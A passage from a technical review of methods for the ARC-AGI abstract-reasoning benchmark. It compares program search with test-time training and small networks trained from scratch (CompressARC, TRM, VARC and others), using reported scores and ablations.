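| Network by Li, training by Akyürek | 53.0% | 61.9% | 8.9 |

Three combinations are too few to show where this trend would end. Part of each gain may also come from adding another solver, whether or not it writes programs. The program writer adds a second model with eight billion weights and up to 20,000 more candidates per puzzle, and any extra solver of that size might find a few more answers. The right control would be to give the same computation to a second grid predictor. That would probably add less, since Li and colleagues found that grid predictors tend to solve the same puzzles, but nobody knows how much of the 8.9-point gain comes from writing programs.

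Even if the whole difference remained, it would show that the programs were useful, not that they were necessary. The claim that abstract reasoning needs symbolic search is about every possible method, and the 40 puzzles show only that one network, with one training procedure, failed where programs succeeded. The network also solved about 100 puzzles that the program-writing model missed, which doesn't prove that predicting grids is indispensable either.

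At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues made the argument more carefully, writing that the best systems using only one approach scored around 40%, so only a combination could compete for the top. This claim described the systems of the day, and it was doubtful even then. MindsAI had reached 55.5% on the private puzzles with a network that predicted grids. ARC Prize's account of Berman's 53.6% mentions only Python functions, though Chollet and colleagues class his system as a combination.

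Li and colleagues predicted that cleverer program search and more data for grid predictors were both unlikely to be fruitful. They called for representations that merge the two approaches, such as programs whose basic operations are neural networks. But elsewhere in the paper they expected a strong payoff from smarter program search, and that forecast has held up better. Within a year, Pang's system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 using ordinary Python, a stronger language model and a growing library. It changed no weights during the test, so performance at that level does not require gradient descent at inference either.

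## Hand-written knowledge and search inside test-time training systems

Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests. The ARChitects won in 2024 with 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC uses hand-written code to rotate and recolour its grids, trains mostly on puzzles produced by computer programs, and compares several candidate answers before submitting two, though Case and Danger call it "pure-neural". A defender of symbolic search can therefore object that these systems already contain symbols and search, and that gradient descent is getting credit for what those parts contribute.

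The objection groups parts that do very different things. The ARChitects' 2024 system is the best one for examining them separately, because its developers measured what each step adds and NVARC later reused the design.

### The system that won in 2024

The team's three members, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), describe the system in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. They started from an open language model with eight billion weights and cut its vocabulary of tokens, the units a model reads and writes, from more than 120,000 to 64. Each grid cell then takes exactly one token, whereas an ordinary language model may merge neighbouring digits into one. They trained an adapter on puzzles from Re-ARC, Hodel's generator code, for 98 hours on one data-centre processor.

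For each test puzzle, the solver then trains a fresh adapter for 64 gradient steps on rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of the demonstrations. This takes 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

In the 2024 contest, unlike in this published version, the ARChitects trained on several test puzzles at once, according to their account of the following year's entry. The 53.5% score therefore came from test-time training, but without a separate set of weights for each puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues found that sharing an adapter across puzzles lowered their own score, so it may have lowered the contest entry's score too.

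### Searching through grids, cell by cell

Akyürek and colleagues took the network's most likely colour for each cell, which produces a single grid. The ARChitects instead use a depth-first search, which follows one partial answer to its end, goes back to the last cell where another colour was possible, and continues from there. The search multiplies the probabilities of the chosen colours and drops a partial answer as soon as the product falls below a cut-off, which was 17% in the contest and is 9% in the published version.

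In the small puzzle from the first section, the top row of the right answer is 2 2 0. The rival rule that swaps colours 1 and 2 gives 1 2 0, and the same grid otherwise. With invented probabilities and a cut-off of 9%, the search through the top row goes like this:

```
First cell      Second cell             Third cell

2  0.60         2  0.90 → 0.54          0  0.95 → 0.51  keep
                1  0.08 → 0.05  drop
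1  0.30         2  0.80 → 0.24          0  0.95 → 0.23  keep
                1  0.10 → 0.03  drop
0  0.06  drop
```

Recolouring without mirroring would give a first cell of 0. That value fails the cut-off, so the search skips the cells after it. The search then continues to the second row of the grid from each of the two first rows that passed.

The probabilities of all complete answers add up to at most 1, so no more than 11 answers can pass a cut-off of 9%, even though there are a billion ways to colour a three-by-three grid. The solver runs the search on 16 versions of the puzzle, turns the results back to the original orientation and merges duplicates. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, Franzen and colleagues report an average of 9.3 candidates per puzzle, with the right grid among them for 76.0% of the puzzles.

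The ARChitects' search is explicit, since the solver generates distinct candidates and ranks them, but it isn't symbolic, because the candidates are grids, not rules. It is also much less able than program search to find answers to which the model gives low probability. Greenblatt's system could use a program that the language model rarely wrote, whereas the ARChitects' search discards any grid to which the network gives a probability below 9%. For a correct grid of 900 cells to pass that threshold, the network must give the right colour a probability of about 99.7% in a typical cell, so it must have nearly solved the puzzle before the search can help.

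Searching further hardly improved the score. With the cut-off lowered to 0.5%, the right grid was among the candidates for 83.5% of the puzzles, but the share solved rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%. Generating the candidates took more than eight times as long, and the solver had to choose from about 85 instead of nine, with no independent way to check which was right.

### Sixteen views of each candidate

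To choose two answers, the solver goes back to the same network. It rotates, flips and recolours the puzzle and a candidate *s* together in 16 new ways, and multiplies the probabilities the network gives to the candidate in each view:

score(*s*) = p₁(*s*) × p₂(*s*) × … × p₁₆(*s*)

Suppose there were only three views, and one candidate got probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.01 while another got 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. The first has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.33, but the second has the higher product, 0.0225 against 0.0056. A right answer should stay right when the puzzle is rotated, so a grid that gets almost no probability in one view is suspect even if it does well in the others. On the public evaluation puzzles, ranking candidates by the product solved 71.6%, compared with 66.6% for the average and 63.5% for the highest single probability.

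Franzen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If one combines the views by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling, the result satisfies

error of the combination = average error of the views + ln *Z*

Here "error" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, and *Z* is the sum of the geometric means over all possible answers. *Z* is 1 when the views agree and less than 1 when they disagree, so ln *Z* is zero or negative. The combination's error is therefore never larger than the average error of the individual views. An ordinary average of the probabilities has the same guarantee, so the reason to prefer the product is the experimental result.

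Adding the steps one at a time gave these scores on the same 400 puzzles, with two different starting models:

| Version | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, two random answers | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| With test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| With one answer from each of 16 views, keeping the two most probable | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| With ranking by product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
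| With depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26 points, and the steps after it added another 27. Most of those 27 came from looking at the puzzle from 16 perspectives. Depth-first search, the step that most resembles the old program search, added only four.

The team added the steps in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how well a network with fixed weights would have done with the views and the ranking. Sudoku gives a hint, because its rules never change and Franzen and colleagues therefore used no test-time training there. They combined the search and the product with a network they had trained on 128,000 sudokus. This system solved 53% of 1,000 new sudokus, and the product picked the right grid whenever it was among the candidates. However, sudoku answers are much easier to check than ARC answers, and the solver does not have to infer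 the rules.

### Symmetries chosen by people

A few lines of hand-written code generate the views, turning a handful of demonstrations into many exercises. A grid has eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without a flip), ten colours can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, and three demonstrations can appear in six orders, which gives about 174 million versions of one puzzle.

The code that rotates and recolours puzzles is a symbolic component in the ordinary sense, because it is made of named operations such as "rotate". By the definitions used here, it is neither a symbolic method nor search, because it doesn't represent any puzzle's rule or produce candidates to choose between. In Chollet's terms it is a prior, the assumption that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves it just as solvable. A mirroring operation in a program-search solver is also a prior, but it can become a step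 in the answer, whereas the test-time training solver undoes every rotation before it submits anything.

A prior can still be indispensable. Akyürek and colleagues' solver solved 55% fewer puzzles without transformed exercises, and the 75-million-weight network that Cognizant trained from scratch also relies on augmentation and on reranking its candidates. Because these solvers all use some symbolic *components*, ARC gives little support to the 2024 preprint's claim that such components may be unnecessary. The same group's experiment on text tasks, which used no hand-written transformations, is better evidence for that claim.

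### Puzzles made by programs

The objection is strongest for training puzzles, because people or models have written their rules down as programs. Re-ARC has a hand-written generator for each of the 400 public training puzzles, and a second program for each that checks the examples. It adds new grids but no new rules. Franzen and colleagues trained only on Re-ARC before the test, to avoid what they call "conceptual leakage", where a training puzzle happens to be of the same type as a test puzzle and makes the test puzzle much easier.

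According to Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, NVARC's developers instead trained their network on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, of which about 90% were synthetic. Language models wrote the synthetic puzzles and their code, and running the code produced the grids. BARC's training puzzles were made in a similar way.

So the training data are fully symbolic, with an explicit program behind each rule. Developers who generate many puzzles and discard the bad ones are also searching, but they are searching for puzzles, and they finish before the solver sees the one it must answer. The solver doesn't have the programs at test time, though a defender of symbolic methods can reply that they have already shaped its weights. A network trained on 100,000 rules may only need to recognise the hidden one, in which case the gradient steps would be selecting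 from knowledge that the programs supplied.

Nguyen and Trinh ran the most direct test of whether more programs of this kind improve reasoning on ARC. They built 12,000 rules as programs in a small formal language, without a language model. They kept a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of test grids, and a puzzle only if its grids ruled out a shortlist of similar rules and a dozen shortcuts, such as copying or cropping the input. This produced 95,993 puzzles of unusually high formal quality.

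Training on synthetic puzzles did not improve results on real ARC puzzles in two experiments. NVARC's released model scored an average of 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Further training on ARC's own human-made puzzles raised the average to 31.72%, but a model trained on both those puzzles and the whole synthetic collection scored 28.61%. In the other experiment, training on 36,000 puzzles generated by 72 short programs raised accuracy on new puzzles from the same programs from 5.8% to 61.7%, but the number of test grids solved in real ARC puzzles fell from 9 to 8 out of 47.

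The network had plainly learned what the 72 programs do, but it was no better at ARC. This may be partly because Nguyen and Trinh's puzzles don't look like real ones. In the larger collection, for example, every puzzle has a colour key along the border, and its rule carries out its steps in a fixed order. NVARC's model had also already seen many synthetic puzzles, so we can infer little from the experiments about how it would have done without any. The ARChitects were similarly disappointed in 2025 by puzzles based on computer-game screens. Only one in 50 to 100 seemed novel and interesting, and a hand-picked set of 150 improved the scores too little to justify making more.

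The training data's usefulness therefore doesn't seem to come from having an explicit program behind it. Synthetic puzzles also aren't necessary for a moderate score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC's own puzzles and scored 44% on the public set.

### NVARC and its several scores

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, two researchers at NVIDIA, built NVARC. According to its repository, the system combines synthetic puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 solver, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. The main network is a Qwen3 language model with four billion weights and a vocabulary of just 16 tokens.

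Nguyen and Trinh describe how the released version solves a puzzle. It trains a new adapter on 128 transformed copies of the demonstrations, then runs a depth-first search on 16 views of each test input with a cut-off of 20%. That leaves at most five candidates per view. The solver scores each candidate *s* in eight fresh views:

score(*s*) = number of times the search found *s* + average of ln p(*s*) over the views

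The second term is the logarithm of a geometric mean of probabilities, so this score is the ARChitects' product with a vote added. One extra hit in the search raises the score as much as multiplying that mean by *e* (about 2.7).

The ARChitects spent the first half of the 2025 contest improving the same design. They made the search about 4.7 times faster, lowered the cut-off to 7% and scored candidates in 32 views. With these changes, they reached 16.94% on the live leaderboard. NVARC got 27.64%. If NVARC's contest entry used a cut-off like that of its released version, it searched less and still did far better, so the search is unlikely to explain its lead. Its larger collection of training puzzles is a better explanation, though the two teams also used different models.

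Later papers give several scores for NVARC, mostly because the scores refer to different puzzles or versions. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the live Kaggle leaderboard uses the 120 semi-private puzzles and the final ranking uses the 120 private ones.

| Score | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|
| 24.03% | The 2025 entry on the private puzzles |
| 27.64% | The 2025 entry on the semi-private puzzles |
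| 29.72% | The released model, which came later, on the semi-private puzzles |
| 28.96% | The average of four runs by Nguyen and Trinh on the semi-private puzzles |

The official results list 24.03% as the private score, at $0.20 per puzzle, so NVIDIA seems to have misattributed it to the public leaderboard. The 27.6% that Das and colleagues list among scores on the public puzzles is evidently the semi-private score.

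The repeated runs also provide the baseline missing from Case and Danger's argument for hybrids. Their combined solver scored 31.53%, which is 2.6 points above NVARC's average on its own. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from repeated runs of identical systems built on NVARC's model have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The symbolic solver may well have helped, but a 2.6-point gain from one run, or about three puzzles, could also be luck.

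It is harder to say how much of NVARC's score depends on gradient descent during the test. When Nguyen and Trinh removed both the test-time training and the search, and had a larger language model choose among sampled answers, the score fell to 10.42%. Because that run changed so much at once, we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing the training and how much from removing the search. In a small test without the search, gradient steps raised the number of synthetic puzzles solved from 2 to 6 out of 30, and the number of test grids solved in real puzzles from 2 to 3 out of 18.

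### A solver that revises the whole grid

The ARChitects dropped the depth-first search from their final entry in 2025. They had noticed that a network that fills in cells in order can't go back to correct earlier ones, and that this hurts performance on puzzles where the whole layout of the answer matters. They switched to a masked-diffusion model, which starts with every cell of the answer hidden and predicts them all together.

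The solver trains this model on the demonstrations for 128 steps, then feeds the model's predictions back into it 102 times. At each pass, every cell also gets the signal that normally marks a hidden cell, which in practice makes the model revise its whole guess. On hard puzzles the guesses keep switching between several grids, and the solver submits the two that came up most often.

This entry scored 21.67% on the live leaderboard and 16.53% on the private puzzles, which earned second place. A separate model predicted the size of the answer and was right only about 85% of the time, so the system lost about one puzzle in seven to wrong sizes alone. The system counts and ranks the grids it produces, which is a simple form of explicit search, although it does no branching search.

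### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest is the last official one to use ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the standings during the contest come from scores on the semi-private puzzles, but scores on the private puzzles decide the winners. Nguyen and Trinh wrote in November 2026 that private scores were not yet available, so their semi-private runs are only a provisional guide to which methods work best.

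In those runs, systems designed differently from NVARC scored higher. Under the contest's limits of four modest processors and 12 hours, Nguyen and Trinh's best version of the NVARC model averaged 33.06%. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that reasons in words before it answers, reached 44.03%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model of the same family, reached 56.67%. Neither Qwen model trains on the test puzzle. Both write Python programs that the system checks on the demonstrations, so an explicitly symbolic part has returned. However, Nguyen and Trinh changed several other things as well, and the reasoning may account for most of the gain.

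### Searching for a grid is not searching for a rule

Those who credit gradient descent can answer much of the objection by pointing out that the ARChitects' and NVARC's networks produce answers without ever stating a rule. Many rules can produce the same grid, so a candidate grid doesn't stand for any one of them. More importantly, the solver can't apply a grid to a new input, so it can't check the grid against the demonstrations as it could a program.

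This reply convinces me only that the puzzles these systems solve did not require a search through explicit rules at test time. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) describes trying a network in the same contest that searched through programs and trained on its own attempts during the test. It solved none of the private puzzles. He calls the system incomplete, so its failure doesn't settle whether program search can work, but the successful entries were evidently not doing the same kind of search.

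The reply gives much weaker support to the claim that gradient descent at inference is sufficient. In the ARChitects' published system, the larger model solved 44.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with test-time training and two random answers, and 71.6% after its developers added the views, the ranking and the search. The lower score is the fairer measure of what gradient descent achieved without help in choosing an answer. Even then, the network had first trained on examples that programs generated from 400 known rules, and its exercises during the test relied on symmetries that people had picked. With that preparation, gradient descent was enough for somewhat under half of an easier, public set of puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, no one has published a comparable breakdown on a full set of hidden puzzles.

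## Networks trained on puzzles alone

A network that had never seen any puzzle except the one it was solving would avoid the objection that gradient steps merely select a rule already learned from program-generated training puzzles. Several groups have built such networks or close approximations, and the best solves about a third of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles, starting from random weights.

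These networks also make it easier to see what gradient descent contributes. Language-model solvers get the demonstrations in the prompt as well as in the training exercises. Most of the networks below receive only one grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only by changing the network's parameters.

### The shortest description of one puzzle

CompressARC, described in full in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), starts each puzzle with new random weights. It has 76,000 weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the smallest language model Akyürek and colleagues used.

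The idea is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing output, which can be any grid. A program that uses the puzzle's rule can be shorter than one that lists every cell, so the shortest program probably prints the correct output. AlexNot, the symbolic solver, relies on a similar principle.

The small puzzle with the rule "mirror left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2" has 63 known cells and uses five colours. Listing a cell takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so listing all of them takes 146 bits. A program that contains the rule lists only the 36 input cells, which takes 84 bits, and computes the rest. This program is shorter than the full list if stating the rule takes fewer than 63 bits.

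Looking for the shortest program directly would mean trying an unmanageable number of candidates. Liao and Gu instead fix the form of the program and leave only its numbers open. The program draws a set of random numbers *z* and feeds it to the network, which gives a probability for every colour in every cell of every grid, inputs included. Gradient descent then reduces

loss = KL(N(*μ*, *Σ*) ‖ N(0, *I*)) − ln p(known grids | *z*)

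where *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and spread of the distribution that *z* comes from. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and plain noise, and it measures how much information about the puzzle *z* has to carry. The second is the usual error on the known cells. Together they approximate the length of the program. The missing grid appears in neither term, so the network fills it in using whatever regularities made the other grids cheap to describe.

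In one puzzle that Liao and Gu describe, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. After 50 gradient steps, the network's answer had the lines in the right places, and after 350 it had the right colours in the side boxes. By the end, only four of the 18 tables of numbers that make up *z* carried information, and one of them recorded which colour goes with which direction. That table is close to a readable statement of part of the rule, although nobody gave the network a symbol for it. Liao and Gu call the run lucky because the table almost lost its information early on, and the network seldom recovers from such a loss.

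CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles, at about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 4%, according to ARC Prize. It does no branching search, as Chollet and colleagues stress, but it does compare candidate answers. The solver saves the grids the network produces during training and submits the two that come up most often, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. With 1,000 guesses instead of two, it would have solved 33.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

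### What the architecture takes for granted

A network with no training data has to get its assumptions from its design. CompressARC treats all colours except black alike, and does the same for rotated, flipped and reordered versions of a puzzle. Its design enforces this, apart from an asymmetry that Liao and Gu left in one type of layer, while other solvers approximate it by training on transformed copies. If a rule depends on a particular colour or direction, *z* has to encode that information, which adds to the loss.

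Liao and Gu also designed layers for particular jobs, using the public training puzzles as a guide. One shifts a grid by one cell in any of eight directions, and another carries a value along a line across the grid. A few hand-written rules outside the network predict the size of the missing grid and exclude colours that don't appear in the puzzle.

The results follow these choices closely. CompressARC can crop a grid, fill in gaps, join dots with lines and move shapes a short way. It can't count, rotate, reflect or copy shapes, or extend a pattern over a long distance. It would presumably fail the small puzzle, because it can't mirror a grid even though it treats a puzzle and its mirror image alike. Liao and Gu believe that individual layers are responsible for individual abilities, so the objection that the designer supplies the abstraction applies here as it does to hand-written operations.

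They also trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on the demonstration pairs of one puzzle at a time. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. Gradient descent on three examples evidently solves very few puzzles unless the right assumptions come from another source.

The description-length theory explains only part of CompressARC's success, because the loss leaves out the length of the weights. Even at one bit each, 76,000 weights would take up far more space than the small puzzle's 146 bits. Liao and Gu admit that the omission is "somewhat reckless". In one of their examples, the information in *z* dropped sharply partway through training while the answer stayed the same. They think the network had stored that information in its weights, which the loss does not count.

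### Networks that revise their answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted much attention in June 2025. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that a network of 27 million weights scored 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 without pretraining on text. The network has two modules, one that updates often and one that updates rarely, which Wang and colleagues compare to levels of processing in the brain. An outer loop feeds the result back in, so the network can revise its predicted grid several times.

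ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also tested the model's parts by changing one at a time. The two-level design made little difference, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points. The outer loop had a large effect. Allowing a single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

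Revision mattered mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the revision and dropped most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, is a single network *f* with two layers and seven million weights. It works with the input grid *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of working values *z*. One cycle consists of

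*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times, and then *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

Three cycles make one revision, and the model makes up to 16 revisions, so it applies the same two layers up to 336 times. During training, it receives a correction after every revision, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has reached. Unlike a refinement loop that tests programs, it never checks an answer against the demonstrations.

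The model scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on that of ARC-AGI-2. A network of 27 million weights that predicted the answer directly scored 21.0% and 0% on the same sets. On a set of hard sudokus, the model scored 87.4% with two layers and 79.5% with four. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when there is so little data, but says she has no theory to support this.

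On ARC, most of the model's improvement comes very early, although her explanation of why it works emphasises gradual improvement. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a released version of the model scored 38.25% after its first step and 40.5% after its last. Voting across 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle contributed more than the later steps, raising the score for a single answer from 29.25% to 40%.

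### When the networks see the demonstrations

Roye-Azar and colleagues also gave the Tiny Recursive Model the wrong label for each puzzle, and its score fell to zero. This should be expected even if the model had not stored the answers under their labels. The model receives only an input grid and a label, which selects an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted for that puzzle. With the wrong label, the model has no information about which rule to apply.

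The Hierarchical Reasoning Model works in the same way. Both models must therefore train on the demonstrations of every puzzle they will be tested on. Training doesn't include the test outputs, so this isn't cheating. But both models have fixed weights by the time they receive a test input, and they need more training before they can attempt a puzzle added later.

ARC Prize concluded that these models use gradient descent at inference. It trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, without the 560 other puzzles it normally uses, and the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from training on the puzzles the model would have to solve, which is test-time training done in one large batch. When ARC Prize measured the model on hidden puzzles, training and answering took place in a single run of just over nine hours.

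The batch does give the model something that a solver working on one puzzle at a time lacks, since it can learn from the demonstrations of the other test puzzles. The four networks in this table, which includes one described below, differ mainly in this respect:

| Network | Other training data | Training on the test puzzle's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | One puzzle at a time, from random weights |
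| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Public training puzzles and ConceptARC | With all the other puzzles, in the main training run |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Public training puzzles and ConceptARC | With all the other puzzles, in the main training run |
| VARC | Public training puzzles and Re-ARC, in advance | One puzzle at a time, after the main training |

### Puzzles as pictures

VARC (Vision ARC) uses a standard image network. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) point out that ideas such as reflection and gravity are visual, yet most solvers turn the grids into text. Their solver enlarges each grid by a random whole-number factor and places it at a random position on a 64-by-64-cell canvas. The network, a vision transformer with 18 million weights, divides the canvas into two-by-two patches and predicts a colour for each cell.

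The solver first trains on the 400 public training puzzles and about 400,000 extra examples from Re-ARC, Hodel's hand-written generators. For each test puzzle, it then gets a new embedding with random values, and gradient descent adjusts the embedding and the rest of the network together for about 70 seconds. Finally, the solver chooses its answer by a vote across its predictions for 510 views of the test input.

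VARC scored 54.5% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 set. Combining its vision transformer with a U-Net, and running test-time training four times for each model, raised the scores to 60.4% and 11.1%. The ARC-AGI-1 score is then slightly above the 60.2% that Hu and colleagues cite for the average person.

Hu and colleagues started with a version of VARC that treated the grid as a plain sequence of cells. They raised its score by 27.7 percentage points by building in assumptions about images: two-dimensional positions, patches that can span several cells, and random shifts and changes of scale. The changes of scale alone added 6.2 points. Hu and colleagues measured these gains on the same 400 puzzles as the final score of 54.5%, so some of that score may come from design choices that happen to suit those puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored nine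 points lower on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public set, and VARC's score could plausibly drop as much.

When Hu and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained VARC on each test puzzle from random weights, it still scored 26.4%. This was higher than CompressARC's score, even though VARC's network is far less specialised. VARC learned from transformed copies of the demonstrations instead of relying on layers designed for ARC.

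Cognizant's network of 75 million weights has a higher public score than any of these, about 76% on ARC-AGI-1. The company measured this itself on published puzzles. The system also reranks its candidate answers, so the score is weak evidence of what gradient descent achieves by itself.

### The same training for both

VARC's lead of about ten points over the Tiny Recursive Model is hard to interpret because the two were trained so differently. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (October 2026) made their training comparable. They removed the Re-ARC examples from VARC's training and stopped the Tiny Recursive Model from training on the evaluation puzzles in advance, so both networks trained on one test puzzle at a time.

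The researchers define the training budget as

budget = demonstration pairs × transformed versions × presentations of each

A puzzle with three demonstrations, 51 versions and 100 presentations of each has a budget of 15,300, which is VARC's usual amount. The larger budget in the study was 300,300. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck combined four kinds of test-time training with five kinds of pretraining, one of which was none at all. The best scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, next to those from the original papers, were:

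| Training | VARC | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Test puzzle only | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Public training puzzles, then test puzzle | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| As in the original paper | 54.5% | 44.6% |

When both networks are pretrained on the same puzzles, the gap between them shrinks to 2.5 points. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck warn against ranking them, because VARC has more than twice as many weights and each score comes from one run. The more reliable finding is that the larger test-time budget raised the score in every comparison, typically by five or six points. More pretraining didn't always help, and for VARC it was as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

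Training longer on the test puzzle improves results but takes much more computing time. For VARC, the longer training took about half an hour per puzzle on a data-centre processor, compared with two or three minutes for the shorter.

ARC Prize guessed that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model would do about as well as CompressARC if it trained on each puzzle separately. They didn't have time to test this, but the 19.6% for the model's successor is close to the guess. VARC's 35.5% shows that gradient descent from random weights can score well above that with a more suitable network.

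That 35.5% is also the best available answer to the objection about training data, because the network had never seen another puzzle and so could not have learned the rules in advance from program-made examples. It also doesn't state rules or search through them. Its score is close to the 39% that Wind's program search reached on the same public set, and above FairlySymbolic's 27.5%. People still chose the transformations and the canvas, and the solver still votes among its predictions. But it is hard to see how the roughly 140 puzzles it solved, out of 400, could require symbolic search.

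VARC's 54.5%, by contrast, owes much to the program-generated examples in Re-ARC. Its best score without them was 40.0%. The protocols behind the two scores differ in other ways too, but Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck say that the Re-ARC examples greatly improve performance.

### Where the network keeps the rule

VARC learns an embedding of 512 numbers for each puzzle. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that the network mostly stores the puzzle's rule in its other 18 million weights. During ordinary test-time training, the embedding often stays near its random starting values, and preventing it from changing does little harm.

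The group therefore split training into two stages, first adjusting only the embedding with the network frozen, then adjusting the network with the embedding frozen. To test what the embeddings represented, they presented the 400 training puzzles again as if they were new. After embedding-only training, a puzzle's original embedding was among the five nearest to its new one in 86% of cases, compared with 6.5% after ordinary training.

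They also made simple puzzles based on 15 known rules, such as moving a coloured cell one step left or thickening it. After embedding-only training, a linear classifier identified the rule from the embedding every time. After ordinary training, it did so only 11% of the time, hardly better than chance.

Adjusting the embedding alone, with the network frozen, solved 17% of the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In this setup, gradient descent can only select from rules the network already knows, because the embedding can call up only what the network can already carry out. VARC scores 54.5% when every weight can change, so on most of the puzzles it solves, the gradient steps seem to do more than select. But the frozen network may often have found the right rule and applied it with a few cells wrong, in which case the later training corrects the execution. Deliège and colleagues argue that benchmarks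 should separate failures to find the rule from failures to apply it, which ARC's exact scoring doesn't do.

In another set of made-up puzzles, a cell moves a certain distance horizontally and vertically. Embedding-only training could handle new combinations of distances that lay between those in its training data, but it failed on combinations outside that range.

### Searching by gradient descent

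The Latent Program Network starts from this division between a rule and the machinery that applies it. In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) trained a network of 178 million weights on Re-ARC examples to represent any puzzle's rule as a code *z* of 256 numbers. One part of the network turns the demonstrations into a first guess at the code, and another applies a code to an input grid to produce an output.

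The weights stay fixed during the test. The solver improves its guess by moving the code in the direction that makes the demonstration outputs more probable:

new *z* = old *z* + step size × gradient of Σ ln p(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the input and output of each demonstration. Suppose the first guess for the small puzzle is a code that mirrors the grid and swaps colours 1 and 2. It reproduces demos 1 and 2 but puts a 1 in demo 3 where there should be a 2. The gradient from that error would move the code towards one that only recolours. On the way it may pass through codes that correspond to no rule a person would recognise.

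Macfarlane and Bonnet report that this procedure doubled the network's score on the evaluation puzzles as they increased the computation 10,000-fold. Moving the code worked better than ordinary test-time training, which changes the weights, when computation was limited, but worse when it was plentiful. A likely reason, given in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), is that a solver with fixed weights can combine the basic operations it learned in training but can't add new ones. The failure of VARC's embeddings on rules outside the training data fits this explanation.

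The Latent Program Network uses gradient descent to move a single code through the space of codes, so it isn't searching if search means comparing separate alternatives. Yet it has one of the main advantages of program search, because each code is a compact candidate for the rule. The solver can run a code on the demonstrations to find its errors, then run it on a new grid. The candidate grids that the ARChitects' solver ranks can't be used in this way. A solver could also search the same space explicitly without symbols, by drawing 1,000 codes at random and keeping the one that fits best.

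Choosing between symbolic search and gradient descent therefore involves two separate decisions. A designer decides what represents the rule, which may be a program, a short code or the whole set of weights, and how the solver finds it, either by comparing candidates or by following a gradient. For example, Liao and Gu derive CompressARC as a search for the shortest program, but carry out that search by gradient descent on a network.

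The claim that search is necessary is much weaker once it is separated from the claim that rules must be discrete and explicit, because gradient descent through a space of rules can do the same job as search. The second claim remains, with the need for such rules supposedly greatest when several interact. That need should show on ARC-AGI-2, and all the small networks do badly there. VARC's combined version scored 11.1% on the public evaluation set, while AlexNot, which has no neural network, scored 13.33%, a difference of about three puzzles out of 120. But FairlySymbolic, which is just as explicit, solved only three puzzles in all, so explicit rules don't guarantee success on these puzzles.

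## Reasoning in words, with no program search and no weight updates

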